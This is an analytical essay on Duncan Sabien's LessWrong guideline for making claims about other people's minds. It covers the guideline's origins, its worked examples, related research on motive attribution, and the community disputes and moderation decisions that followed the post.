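# Duncan Sabien's guideline on making claims about other people's minds

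## The post, its guidelines and where the tenth came from

The writer and teacher Duncan Sabien published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* on the internet forum LessWrong in January 2023. The post is a list of guidelines for arguing well, with a long commentary. The tenth and last guideline concerns claims about other people's minds, such as what they really think, what they want, or whether they are lying or confused. Sabien asks anyone who makes such a claim to meet the highest standard they can. The advice applies to psychologizing, the common habit of explaining what someone says by their supposed motives or mental state instead of answering it.

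Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, a long series of blog posts he had written about human reasoning. LessWrong's *New User's Guide* (2023) calls one way of reasoning more rational than another if it leads to true beliefs and good decisions more often. People who want to get better at this call themselves rationalists or, more carefully, aspiring rationalists. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and they can warn people, limit how often they post, or ban them.

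LessWrong has rules and people who enforce them, but Sabien's list is not part of those rules. The administrator's guide links to the list and describes it as unofficial but "suggestive of the culture around here".

Before writing the post, Sabien had spent some years thinking about how people argue. The notes to *Being Rational in the Modern World*, a podcast interview from July 2021, mention lectures with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and a job at an organisation looking for ways to build provably safe AI. LessWrong's archive dates the post to 02:40 UTC on 27 January 2023, when it was still the evening of the 26th in the United States. The post received nearly 200 comments. Sabien has since moved to Substack.

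### The guidelines

There are eleven, because Sabien starts counting at zero. In brief:

0. Expect good discourse to take energy.
1. Don't say things that are straightforwardly false.
2. Keep track of what you observed and what you inferred, and let other people see which is which.
3. Work out roughly how confident you are, and tell people.
4. Make claims clear, explicit and falsifiable, or admit that you aren't doing so.
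5. Aim for convergence on truth, and behave as if the other person is aiming for it too.
6. Don't jump to conclusions. Keep at least two hypotheses that fit the information you have.
7. Take care when you interpret or summarise someone, and separate what they said from what you think it implies.
8. Let people restate, clarify or retract a point that came out wrong.
9. Don't exploit ambiguous words or categories. This covers the "motte-and-bailey", the trick of asserting something bold and retreating to something modest when anyone objects.
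10. Hold yourself to "the absolute highest standard" when you directly model or assess other people's internal states, values and thought processes.

Several earlier guidelines already limit claims about another person's mind. "He's lying" is usually an inference (the second guideline), usually has a rival explanation (the sixth), and often depends on reading an implication into someone's words (the seventh). The tenth guideline requires extra care with these claims in particular, and Sabien's reasons for it are mostly social.

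Sabien warns readers against relying on the short versions of the guidelines. They are mnemonics for people who already understand the fuller idea, and a newcomer may extrapolate from them very confidently in the wrong direction. Sabien therefore asks anyone who finds a flaw in a one-line guideline to read the longer explanation before objecting. The request is fair, but readers remember and quote the single line, and in the tenth guideline that line includes "absolute", the strongest word on the list.

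### What Sabien means by a guideline

Sabien uses the word "guideline" for a practice where a bit of extra effort usually helps, so rationalists should try to do it substantially more than strangers do in ordinary conversation. People should also be open to requests to follow a guideline. If a commenter runs together what she saw and what she concluded, and someone politely asks her to separate the two, she should by default take the request as friendly and cooperative, not as a nuisance or a social attack. A guideline is only an approximation. Sabien predicts that a typical member of the public who practised one for a month would think and communicate more clearly, but adds that perfect obedience doesn't guarantee a good discussion and that a breach isn't necessarily bad.

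Sabien then puts the same idea in terms of priors, the expectations one holds before looking at a particular case. People who do what a guideline recommends will get good results more often than people who merely fail to do it, who will in turn do better than people who do the opposite. Most people who actively do the opposite will have some motive other than speaking the truth, finding it or helping others find it. Sabien concludes that the burden of proof falls on whoever departs from a guideline. That person should have a specific reason, know what it is, and be willing to discuss it with anyone who asks. Many departures will still be correct.

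The claim about the hundred people is a little awkward here because it is itself a claim about other people's minds, and Sabien offers no evidence for it beyond experience. But it is about a crowd rather than any named person. It also doesn't justify concluding that the particular person who has just broken a guideline has a bad motive, because that person may be one of the green marbles.

Under the tenth guideline, people may still say that someone is lying or deluded, but they need a reason they can state. If that person objects or asks how they know, they should treat the challenge as legitimate.

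The zeroth guideline addresses people who find the guidelines exhausting. Sabien argues that good discourse doesn't happen by default, or nobody would have a separate name for it. Without steady effort, it decays into something like the rest of the internet. Sabien doesn't ask for high effort in every comment or require any particular user to do a hard thing at any particular moment, but thinks people who lack the energy to meet the standard should lean toward saying nothing. People often complain that if they had to try that hard they would never speak, and Sabien reports that the usual answer is "correct, thank you." Sabien compares them to a customer who threatens to boycott Costco over its mask requirement, and grants that it would be nice if nobody had to wear a mask but says the store can manage without that customer.

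Sabien makes an exception for cases where the effort is unnecessary for some more basic reason, not merely tiring. Otherwise, the zeroth and tenth guidelines together imply fairly clearly that people who think someone is arguing dishonestly, but don't have the energy to show why, should keep it to themselves. As a result, some true accusations will be made late or not at all. Sabien accepts losses of this kind in general terms, arguing that no single contribution is worth damaging the conditions that make good conversation possible.

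Sabien thinks single remarks deserve this much care because little things add up, and the post refers readers to an earlier essay, *Concentration of Force* (2021), for the argument. The essay gives the example of a person with a sweet tooth, who finds it very hard to stop eating Oreos when an open packet is on the table. Walking past them in the supermarket is easier, though still a struggle. The solution is to pause when taking a shopping cart and decide whether to buy Oreos on this trip. A small effort early on replaces a large one later, and Sabien thinks conversations have similar moments just before they turn hostile. By that logic, it makes sense to take care over an accusation about someone's motives. However, Sabien argues through stories and has no data on how often one careless remark ruins a discussion.

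### Thirteen admired communicators

For more than a year, Sabien tried to derive norms of good discourse from principle while guessing at the objections that various kinds of LessWrong reader would raise. The drafts sprawled, and Sabien scrapped them. Sabien then took a much simpler approach, listing about a dozen unusually good rationalist communicators and writing down what made their way of talking stand out.

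*Basics of Rationalist Discourse* lists thirteen people, including Yudkowsky, Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Kelsey Piper, Nate Soares, Scott Garrabrant and Oliver Habryka. Sabien estimates that they follow its guidelines 10 to 1,000 times as often as the general population, and 2 to 10 times as often as the median LessWrong user.

Those numbers are impressions. Sabien did not sample anyone's writing and count, and a range from ten to a thousand is very loose. Still, they show that Sabien sees a huge gap between these thirteen and the public, and a much smaller one between them and other LessWrong users.

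Sabien draws a stronger conclusion, that the guidelines are "descriptive of good discourse that already exists" and that the post merely turns the description into advice. This is somewhat circular, because Sabien chose people whose discourse Sabien admired and then wrote down what was admirable about it. The result is bound to reflect one reader's taste, which may be excellent, but the method can't show that the thirteen are worth reading because of these habits and not because, say, they know a lot. The post also doesn't match guidelines to people, and the tenth guideline has no example of one of the thirteen being scrupulous about other people's minds. Sabien concedes that some of the thirteen fall short in one or two places, and that they do other things too advanced for a list of basics.

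Rob Bensinger, one of the thirteen, soon wrote a rival list, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). He liked Sabien's version but thought it "felt somewhat different" from the basics as he understood them. This suggests that another careful observer of the same community would have written a different list, though it doesn't refute Sabien, since people are often poor judges of what is distinctive in their own manner. A third post, *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* (2023), objects to the whole genre. It argues that the laws of probability and decision theory apply to any discussion that achieves anything, so there is no special rationalist kind. Similarly, physics can explain why a motor runs badly, yet nobody speaks of "physicist motors" as a special kind of motor. The post still accepts most of the items on both lists as sensible advice.

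### The older pledge

The tenth guideline descends more clearly from "Sabien's Sins", a pledge from Facebook several years earlier, than from the thirteen communicators. Sabien reprints the pledge at the end of the post, mostly as a historical curiosity. Signatories, who include Bensinger, promise to give up five tactics, which Sabien calls asserting the unfounded, overlooking the inconvenient, eliding the investigation, indulging in presumption and hiding in the grey. They also promise to say so when they deliberately depart from these norms, to welcome feedback, and to stand up visibly for others who keep to them. They do not promise to put up with bad actors forever, or to keep observing the norms where nobody else does and they would only lose by it.

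Sabien drew the pledge from frustration with three or four years of online argument, and described it as the latest in a series of patches, each covering about seventy percent of the remaining distance to adequate discourse. The first patch was ordinary Western norms, such as the one against ad hominem attacks. The second was rationalist norms, such as never claiming to be 100 percent sure. The third came from practices such as Circling, a group exercise in which people say aloud what they notice in themselves and in one another, and Nonviolent Communication, a method for stating observations and feelings without blame. Sabien's example from the third is the phrase "I'm noticing that I have a story about you". Someone who talks like this is already presenting a belief about another person's mind as an interpretation, and the pledge builds on that habit.

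The relevant sin is "indulging in presumption". Signatories promise not to make authoritative claims about what others think, intend or experience without explicit justification. They may still voice suspicions, make predictions and argue for hypotheses. They also promise to remember how much people's inner lives vary, and not to discount what others say about themselves "without strong and compelling reason". They will distinguish between saying that a behaviour often goes with a belief and saying that a particular person who behaved that way must hold it. They will keep even their most confident hypotheses open to disproof, and avoid sneers and insinuations.

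The tenth guideline is both broader and vaguer than the pledge. It covers all direct modelling or assessment of another mind, including tentative guesses, while the pledge applies its main test to authoritative claims. The pledge requires explicit justification, but the guideline sets a "highest" standard without defining it, although Sabien's commentary suggests several things to do. The guideline's text also omits the pledge's emphasis on self-report. Some of that emphasis remains in the eighth guideline, where Sabien recommends generally taking people at their word when they say "that is not what I'm trying to say", but this concerns what someone meant by a sentence, and the pledge also covered their thoughts and intentions.

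The pledge is easier to apply to a particular comment than the tenth guideline. Suppose a commenter writes that another user defends a certain diet only because he has wasted a year on it. A signatory to the pledge could check this line by line. The commenter has made an authoritative claim about a motive and given no justification. If the dieter has said that he defends the diet because his blood tests improved, the commenter has also set that explanation aside without giving a reason. Under the tenth guideline alone, a reader can say that the remark falls well short of the highest standard, but it is much harder to say how far the commenter would have to improve it before it passed.

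## How the guideline is meant to work

Sabien writes in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* that the tenth guideline is "the least about epistemic hygiene, and the most about social dynamics" of all the guidelines. Epistemic hygiene means the habits that keep a person's beliefs accurate. Sabien thinks the tenth guideline helps a little with those habits, but deserves its emphasis for practical reasons.

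Sabien has in mind someone who believes they know another person's mind better than that person does, or who believes the other person is lying about it. If they say so, the other person tends to feel attacked, which Sabien considers reasonable, and to start defending their honesty or sanity. Meanwhile, nobody makes progress on the original question. Once the commenter says the dieter just doesn't want to admit he wasted a year, the dieter will probably want to talk about his motives instead of his blood tests.

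A ban on such remarks would prevent this, but Sabien rejects one because people are sometimes crazy, sometimes lie, and are sometimes wrong about their own minds in ways that outsiders can see. A ban would be "crippling to anyone trying to see clearly", so people must be able to think and discuss these things even though they are rude. Sabien asks for effort in proportion to the importance of the claim, so if it is really important to tell someone that their mind isn't working properly, it is important enough to do carefully.

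This reasoning covers less than the guideline does. The guideline applies to "modeling" other people as well as assessing them. People can model others silently, and a silent thought doesn't put anyone on the defensive, so the reasons for taking care in private have to come from the earlier guidelines.

### Four versions of one accusation

Sabien illustrates the guideline by rewriting one remark three times. The original, "You're obviously crazy," is a claim of fact about a person, and the word "obviously" implies that there is no point in their arguing.

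The first rewrite is "This seems crazy to me." The speaker now reports an impression of what the other person said, not of the person. It is hard to dispute, since the speaker presumably does have that impression. That makes it safer than the original, though it gives the other person nothing to answer.

In the next rewrite, the speaker is having a hard time making sense of the remark and is seriously considering that it makes no sense and the other person is "confused/crazy". By admitting the difficulty, the speaker leaves room for a more charitable explanation, though Sabien doesn't state it. The remark may be sensible, and the speaker may have failed to follow it.

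The final version is much longer. The speaker says that the remark sounds more likely to come from "some disorganized or broken thought process" than from anything grounded in reality. The speaker then apologises for being rude and says that if the other person can pass some concrete test, the speaker will put much less weight on the idea that they can't reason about this subject. Sabien leaves the test blank for the reader to fill in.

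Most people would probably rather hear "This seems crazy to me", which friends say to each other all the time, than a considered opinion that their thinking is disorganised or broken. The final version is also more confident than the one before it, because it treats as the likelier explanation what the earlier version only seriously considered. It improves accountability, because the accuser has taken a definite position and said what would count against it. The accused can then do more than protest, and onlookers can hold the accuser to the offer.

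It is less clear who decides whether the accused has passed. The accuser writes the test and judges the result, since the accuser promises only to revise their own opinion. Someone who finds the test demeaning and refuses to take it may look as if they have failed. Sabien asks for a fair test and not "a token impossibility", but doesn't assign anyone to check that it is fair. Readers can do some of this checking on a public forum. In a private conversation, or in front of an audience that already agrees with the accuser, the accused has little protection beyond asking for a better test. The accuser should treat that request as friendly by default.

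For example, in the comments under *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a user said they could see no difference between holding yourself to a standard and holding someone else to one. Sabien replied that this didn't read like a genuine attempt to figure it out. The user answered that they had tried, and that it was absurd to be told otherwise. Sabien pointed out that he had described only his perception, and then gave reasons for it. The user had listed arguments for a view they already held, had offered no guesses about what the difference might be, and had replied too fast to have thought for even five minutes. Another commenter pointed out that the user might have done their thinking before the exchange began. Sabien agreed that the inference would fail as a strong claim, but thought it was still some evidence.

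Because Sabien gave reasons for his accusation, a bystander could correct it. The careful phrasing did not soothe the accused, who complained about Sabien's "instructor" posture. This was a hard case because the two had clashed before, but the guideline is mostly for hard cases.

### What Sabien asks of the accuser

Sabien recommends three actions, and claims only that they tend to make such conversations "go less reliably badly".

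Part of following the guideline is taking on the social burden of the accusation. The accuser should openly admit that they are making a claim about someone else's mind, and that doing so is rude and somewhat threatening. This matters because if you calmly tell someone that they are irrational and they get upset, their distress looks like proof. People sometimes exploit this by provoking an opponent until the opponent seems hysterical. An accuser who has already said "this is a rude thing to say, and you'd be entitled to be annoyed" has given up that advantage.

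Another way to follow the guideline is to give reasons, with quotations and references, so that other people can check the accuser's reasoning instead of relying on the accuser's judgement. The commenter in the diet argument would have to quote the passages where the dieter seemed to dodge evidence, and some readers might disagree that the passages show this.

Finally, the accuser should state what would show that the accusation is wrong, so that the other person has a way to rebut it. Sabien suggests imagining a world in which you are mistaken, and asking how you would tell it apart from the world you think you are in. The commenter might say, "If you'd told people a year ago that you would quit unless your blood tests improved, I'd drop this." That is a decent test because the dieter could pass it, whereas nobody could meet a demand like "Prove to me that you aren't rationalising."

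Sabien also describes how people tend to feel when they are about to break the guideline. They feel that the other person's conduct allows only one interpretation, that the person is threatening norms that all further conversation depends on, or that the audience must learn at once to stop listening to that person. Each feels like a justification for speaking bluntly, so it helps to have a list of them in advance. People who are right about a liar will often feel the same way, so the feelings don't show that the suspicion is false, but they are a reason to slow down and check.

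The post includes sample requests for responding to claims about one's own mind. In one, the speaker asks the accuser to stop making assertions about what is in the speaker's mind. In another, the speaker asks whether the accuser can think of any reason for holding the speaker's position that doesn't involve being "badwrong dumbcrazy". In a third, the speaker complains that the accuser seems to be building an argument that would dismiss anything the speaker might say, and asks what the accuser thinks they know and why they think they know it.

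The sample requests for the other guidelines are mostly mild, but Sabien deliberately made the ones for this guideline sound hostile, because such requests usually are hostile by the time anyone needs them. Sabien thinks the accused deserve some leeway. The request to stop making assertions goes further than the guideline, since it amounts to the ban Sabien rejected. An accuser could reasonably respond by restating the assertion as a hypothesis and giving the evidence for it.

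### How the earlier guidelines help

Most of the technique comes from other parts of the list. The second guideline is to separate what you observed from what you inferred. Sabien thinks people often don't notice that they are inferring. They believe they can see that others are "being nice" or "being assholes", when they saw some behaviour and interpreted it very quickly. People also reason differently, so it is risky to assume that someone said something for the reasons you would have had for saying it.

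Sabien illustrates the guideline by rewriting the accusation "User buttface123 is a dirty liar." In the first rewrite, the writer claims to have caught the user lying three times. In the second, the writer reports seeing the user make false statements in support of their point three times, the last time after the user had replied to a thread containing accurate information. The writer concludes from this that it wasn't simple ignorance and that the user is "doing it on purpose".

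A reader objected that the last rewrite goes in the wrong direction because it makes more inferences than the one before. The reader also said that its claim about purpose is "not in the spirit of 10", since the user might not have bothered to read the accurate information and might still believe what they were saying. Sabien agreed that the rewrite infers more, but defended it for stating its inferences openly so that other people could challenge them. Sabien also thought the example might need a tweak, but two years later the example still had its original wording.

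The reader was right about the ending, but the middle version is more at fault than either of them acknowledged, because saying you caught someone lying already implies that they did it on purpose. The final version at least shows why the writer thinks so, which let the reader find the gap. To meet the tenth guideline, the writer could keep the evidence but present deliberate deception as a best guess, give careless reading as the main alternative, and ask the user how they had interpreted the accurate figures.

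That change relies on the sixth guideline, which asks people to keep at least two hypotheses. Sabien's earlier essay *Split and Commit* (2021) explains the method at length. When evidence seems to imply X, you first split, by asking what kind of world would contain both the evidence and X, and what kind would contain the evidence but not X. Then you commit, by choosing a provisional response to each. Sabien estimates that this takes an extra thirty seconds.

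Splitting means describing a specific alternative to your theory, which goes further than admitting that you might be wrong. Someone who is 85 percent sure that a colleague is lying usually has only a vague idea of what the other 15 percent consists of. After splitting, they can say what it is, for instance that the colleague was working from last month's figures, and they know what they would do in that case. This makes them much more likely to notice when new evidence favours the colleague.

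People often have to act before they know, and Sabien deals with this by distinguishing bets from beliefs. Suppose a bag holds 70 red marbles and 30 green ones, and you must predict the next ten draws. Your best guess is red every time, because red is likelier on each draw. But the chance of ten reds in a row is under 3 percent, so it would be silly to believe you'll get them. Similarly, you may have to treat someone as insincere today, because you must either answer them or not, while still believing that they could easily be sincere.

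The essay's appendix includes a useful addition from a reader, Marcello Herreshoff, who thinks the method needs a third plan, for finding out which of the two worlds you are in. Without it, your first impression will still look right tomorrow and you will act on it. The way out that Sabien offers the accused in the tenth guideline serves this purpose.

The method is easy to apply badly. One commenter on *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* imagined someone protesting, "I do have two hypotheses, they're either evil or stupid!" That technically satisfies the sixth guideline, but both hypotheses blame the other person. In an argument, the most valuable alternative hypothesis is usually that you have misunderstood something. The same commenter suggested that asking the other person to say more might work as well.

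The seventh guideline, on restating other people's views, explains how people often misrepresent each other without meaning to. Strawmanning is usually defined as misrepresenting someone's position as weaker or more extreme than it is, "just so they can then knock it down". Sabien objects to the last part because it presupposes a purpose, and doubts that even a fifth of the strawmanning complaints they have come across involved deliberate deception. More often, one person says A, and the other finds it so obvious that A implies B that they attack B without noticing they made an inference. This looks dishonest to the first person, even though the second believes they are replying directly.

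Sabien's rewrite of "You're strawmanning me" ends more gently than the rewrite of "You're obviously crazy". In the final version of the first, the speaker can't tell whether this is strawmanning or miscommunication, and guesses what the other person took a particular phrase to mean. If the guess is right, they can return to their subject without either having to prove their sanity.

### Whether people misjudge their opponents' motives

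Sabien's advice makes most sense if people often get their opponents' motives wrong. Sabien argues from experience that they do and cites no psychological research, though some exists. For *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges asked people on both sides of two real conflicts why each side was fighting.

In the first of the five studies, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the other one on a scale from 1 to 7. People who rated their own party thought love for its members (4.47) drove it more than hatred of its opponents (3.63). People who rated the other party thought the reverse, giving hate 4.56 and love 3.53. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and only 19 percent were Republican.

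The researchers then put similar questions to 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, using a scale from 1 to 4:

| Who answered | Whose motives | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each side said its own people acted more from love and the other side more from hate, although Palestinians rated love and hate almost equally as motives for their own side. In a further survey of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate than to love were somewhat less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23).

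Waytz and colleagues call the pattern a bias, meaning a tendency in how people respond, not necessarily an error. The two sides' descriptions can't both be accurate, but the numbers don't show who is wrong. Israelis may underrate how much Palestinians act from love, Palestinians may overrate it, or both. Self-descriptions can be biased too, which matters for Sabien's older pledge not to discount what people say about themselves without a strong reason.

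The last study is the most encouraging for Sabien. Some of its 331 American partisans were offered money for judging the other party accurately. Those without the offer rated the other party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. Those with it gave ratings of 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love, reversing the usual pattern. They were also a little more optimistic about reaching agreement, though not significantly more willing to negotiate. This suggests that people can judge opponents more generously when they have a reason to try, which is roughly what Sabien wants them to do without being paid. But a more generous answer isn't always more accurate, and some participants may just have guessed which answer would earn the money.

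None of this tests the guideline itself. The participants rated whole groups in political conflicts, choosing between love and hate. They didn't judge whether a particular person on a forum was lying or confused, and nobody measured whether an apology, a quotation or a fair test makes an accusation easier to hear.

The basic finding has held up in the United States. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, wrote that nobody had replicated it before. They surveyed 635 American partisans in 2018 and another 641 in 2019, and found the same pattern both times, at about the same strength as in the original American study. The pattern remained when 500 people from the second group answered again three months later. The researchers did not preregister their analysis (commit to it publicly beforehand), and they did not repeat the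 Israeli and Palestinian surveys or the experiment with money.

Hughes and Stewart also found that people who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but judged their own party's motives no differently. This fits one of Sabien's warning signs, the feeling that someone is threatening norms that matter a great deal. But the surveys can't show whether the feeling of threat or the harsh judgment comes first, and people who already think their opponents are hateful have an obvious reason to feel threatened by them.

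## What LessWrong users disputed

Ray Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, curated *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, selecting it for wider attention. In a comment on the post, Arnold praised it and expected to use it as a reference, but wrote that the tenth guideline "feels new, and not well-argued-for yet". Arnold thought the other nine followed from Yudkowsky's Sequences or from things most users already accepted.

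Arnold granted that LessWrong users broadly agree on being a bit careful about psychologizing people, but thought that this norm was very fuzzy and that everyone else applied it quite differently from Sabien. Arnold suggested that Sabien might just care about this more than most people do. Arnold didn't expect anyone else to endorse the phrase "absolute highest standard", and invited anyone who did to say so.

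Sabien named only one major disagreement with Arnold's long comment, and it was not about the tenth guideline. So nobody really answered the charge that the guideline was new. New advice can be good, but it fits awkwardly in a list of "basics" that is supposed to describe how good communicators already talk.

Rob Bensinger's rival list supports Arnold here. Bensinger had signed Sabien's older pledge, so he presumably took claims about other people's minds seriously, yet his *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* sets no special standard for them. He recommends distinguishing between what a person literally said, what you think they meant, and what you infer about them as a result, and flagging inferences as inferences. Someone with both habits would rarely write "he's lying" without showing their reasoning. Sabien mostly adds social steps, such as admitting that the accusation is rude and offering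 a way to rebut it.

Sabien has since conceded some of the criticism of the pledge. The current version of the post describes the pledge as closer to Sabien's own preferred norms than to a neutral account of good discourse. Sabien hasn't said the same of the tenth guideline, though it deals with much the same subject.

### The word "absolute"

One reader thought that holding yourself to the absolute highest standard when making claims about other people's minds "feels like it translates to never doing it". The reader called this a quibble over phrasing and thought that fewer such claims would be an improvement anyway. Sabien replied that the guideline "should maybe be toned back a bit!"

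I think the quibble matters more than the reader suggested, because the word mostly affects conscientious people, who need it least. They can never be sure they have met an absolute standard, so they may keep quiet about a real liar, while careless people will assume they have met it and carry on as before.

One commenter took up Arnold's invitation to defend the phrase, and read it as making your best effort to follow the other guidelines, taking no shortcuts and slowing down as much as necessary. They said it didn't mean thinking yourself a terrible person whenever you fall short. This reading is sensible, and it would partly answer the charge of novelty, since the tenth guideline would then just tell people when to apply the other nine most carefully. But another user doubted that most people would understand the phrase that way.

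Sabien's advice in the thread was milder than the guideline's wording. One of the post's sample requests asks the other person to pass an "ITT", or Ideological Turing Test, which means stating someone's view well enough that they would accept it as their own. A reader complained that this is very hard, because producing anything better than a strawman might take longer than the discussion itself, and connected the difficulty with the tenth guideline. Sabien suggested admitting this, offering the strawman anyway and asking the other person to point out what it gets wrong. The reader called this ingenious, but it falls far short of the absolute highest standard, since the speaker knowingly offers a crude model of another mind.

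A moderator raised a related worry about the zeroth guideline, under which people too tired to meet the standards should lean toward saying nothing. The moderator compared this to learning social skills, where people often have to go through a stage of asking rudely before they learn to ask politely. If you allow only polite requests, some people will stop asking altogether. This worry applies most to the tenth guideline, which sets the highest standard. Another commenter opposed Sabien more strongly, advising anyone who strongly suspects a particular intention behind a claim to "be honest and say so explicitly".

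### "Be careful" as advice

The commenter who joked about having two hypotheses, "they're either evil or stupid", also criticized the tenth guideline. The commenter thought it probably pushes many people in the right direction, but that it concerns an area of deep skill and amounts to saying "be careful", which isn't a reliable guideline. The criticism carries some weight because the commenter seems to have been one of Sabien's thirteen models, and didn't think the list came very close to describing how they wrote.

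This objection is fair to the one-line version of the guideline, but less so to the commentary, where Sabien lists three things an accuser can do. Still, none of the three includes a standard for how strong your evidence must be before you speak. Bensinger's separation of words, meaning and inference is easier to practise, because you can tell from a sentence whether you have done it.

Vague standards also give a lot of power to whoever applies them. A commenter imagined a forum where 95 percent of users are creationists and there are about thirty pages of fairly reasonable rules for scientific discussion. The moderators, all creationists, are much keener to find breaches in posts by people who accept evolution, and with so many rules they can usually find one. Sabien agreed about the imaginary forum but thought it differed too much from LessWrong to matter. The commenter answered that something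 like this was why they had given up on LessWrong in the past.

Sabien's list is advice, and nobody was going to ban people for breaching it. But the tenth guideline is unusually easy to enforce selectively. Almost any remark about someone's motives falls short of the highest standard, so a hostile reader can object to whichever ones they dislike.

### The argument with Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz, a longtime commenter who maintains several websites the community uses, joined the exchange to say that the defence of "absolute" was a very strange interpretation. He saw no difference between holding yourself to a standard and holding someone else to one. Sabien asked whether he was "intentionally conflating" the two. This was the first remark in the exchange about anyone's mind, and Sabien raised the possibility of intent before finding out whether Achmiz saw a distinction at all.

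Achmiz asked what the difference was. Sabien offered to explain it very simply if Achmiz genuinely tried to work it out and failed, but found it hard to believe this would be necessary. Achmiz then argued that, whoever the person is, if they perform below the standard, you consider them to have failed and act accordingly. He considered two possible differences, whether you have to act on the failure and who knows about it, and rejected both.

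Sabien said this comment didn't look like a genuine attempt. Sabien later defended that remark as describing only a perception, which was mostly true. But Sabien had also asked Achmiz not to "pass off rehearsing your own position" as the requested attempt. Passing something off means pretending, and Sabien didn't qualify that sentence with "it seems to me".

A bigger problem is that one of Sabien's reasons was wrong. Sabien said Achmiz had offered no hypotheses "at all" about what the difference might be, but Achmiz had raised two, if only to dismiss them. Nobody else in the thread mentioned this. Sabien advises accusers to quote the words that made them suspicious, and doing so here might have exposed the mistake.

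One reader told Sabien, "Your inference isn't valid," and suggested that Achmiz had done his thinking beforehand. Sabien's answer had given Achmiz little new to think about, so a fast reply was to be expected.

Until then Sabien had been quite confident, arguing that out of a thousand people genuinely trying to understand, very few would write something like Achmiz's comment, whereas most people merely paying lip service would. Sabien allowed that appearances can mislead, but wrote that "the safe bet is clear". Sabien did well to retreat from this in public when challenged, but the original confidence was plainly too high.

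The imaginary samples also leave out people who try hard but think in an unfamiliar way. Two other comments suggest that Achmiz could have been one of them. A bystander wrote that the difference wasn't at all clear to them at first either, but that after thinking about it they came up with three guesses. One was that you can stop yourself before you act, but can only respond to other people afterwards. Another participant said that Achmiz tends to leave a gap where he is confused, instead of filling it with guesses as Sabien prefers. If so, his lack of guesses reflects his style and is only weak evidence of how hard he tried.

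Somebody, apparently Sabien, eventually explained the difference to the bystander. People mostly agree with the standards they try to hold themselves to, but they may think the standards others try to hold them to are stupid. Conflicts over standards for other people can therefore go wrong in many more ways. If Achmiz had received these few sentences of explanation when he first asked, his sincerity might never have come up.

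The distinction between a standard you hold yourself to and one that others hold you to is real, but it doesn't settle much about the tenth guideline. Sabien defines a guideline partly as something other people may ask you to follow, so they can hold you to it too.

Vaniver, another of the thirteen, questioned Sabien's conduct in a parallel argument with Achmiz about the fifth guideline. Vaniver objected that Sabien seemed to want proof that Achmiz had understood the point before clarifying it, when someone who had understood wouldn't need the clarification. Sabien replied that the request was only for Achmiz to share the work. Sabien added that Vaniver would have got a different answer to the same question, and described being wary of questions from people with a history of hostility and dismissiveness.

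That is a good reason not to spend an evening explaining something, but it wasn't among the reasons Sabien gave Achmiz, which all concerned a single comment. If the suspicion came partly from years of earlier arguments, readers couldn't check that part.

In a much shorter exchange in the same thread, Sabien named a single major disagreement with Arnold's comment. Someone, apparently Arnold, doubted that there were no others and answered, "I… roll to disbelieve", a joke from role-playing games. The commenter gave no reason for doubting Sabien's self-report and had overlooked the word "major". Sabien repeated the word, the commenter replied "Fair," and the exchange ended. This careless accusation did no harm, whereas the careful one went badly, probably because these two trusted each other and very little was at stake.

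### The critic who couldn't reply

Sabien had blocked Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer and critic of the list, from commenting on Sabien's posts. Davis published his response to the fifth guideline as a separate post, and later wrote another, *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”*. Arnold thought the block and the separate post were both fine uses of the forum's tools. Achmiz thought letting authors block individual users was perhaps the site's worst feature for rational discussion.

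Sabien's justification amounted to a complaint under the tenth guideline. According to Sabien, Davis had confidently called other users insane without finishing what they had written. Achmiz hadn't seen Davis's comment, gathered that someone had deleted or edited it, and declined to judge. Sabien may have been right about Davis, but supplied no quotation or link, so readers had to take the claim on trust, and Davis couldn't answer it in the thread.

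Sabien also wrote that Davis's response read like the work of someone who had seen the one-line version of the fifth guideline and "refused to read the expansion". But Achmiz said he had read the longer explanation and still found Davis's interpretation about right, and another user said they had independently reached a similar one. Sabien had said that the post would urgently need rewriting if half of readers took it Davis's way, but didn't expect that. Two people are far fewer than half the readers, but their comments do show that someone could interpret the guideline as Davis did without refusing to read the expansion.

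In the same discussion, Sabien called the fifth and tenth guidelines the weakest and the most likely to need a rewrite. Sabien had considered asking LessWrong for help with them before publishing, but expected users like Davis to respond with "recalcitrant strawmanning", so posted the list as a finished whole. Sabien thought a productive discussion of those two guidelines would require people to already be following something like them. This may be true, but the guideline about other people's minds missed the early criticism it needed because of how Sabien expected critics to behave.

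A user later offered to add the list to LessWrong's wiki as a consensus guide, but Sabien declined for the time being, citing "reasonably large disagreement" about the same two guidelines.

### What the moderators would enforce

By April 2023 the argument had spread across several posts, and Sabien had banned Achmiz as well. Arnold's *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023) records that Achmiz made comments about Sabien's conduct that Sabien considered false enough to call intentional lying. Achmiz objected to that description.

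Achmiz also made claims about motives when he suggested that Sabien had banned him out of dislike for criticism. When someone quoted Sabien's different explanation, Achmiz agreed that Sabien had said it, and added that it was just what one would expect from a person annoyed at being challenged.

This is partly right. If Sabien would have said the same thing whether or not the accusation was true, his statement is not evidence for or against it. But an accuser who discounts denials needs to name something else that would change their mind. Otherwise the accused can't say anything that counts, which Sabien's advice about giving the other person an out is supposed to prevent.

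Arnold temporarily banned both men from the site, after allowing each up to two comments on the decision. To return, they would have to commit credibly to changing their behaviour, accept a technical limit on their commenting, or stop commenting on other people's posts.

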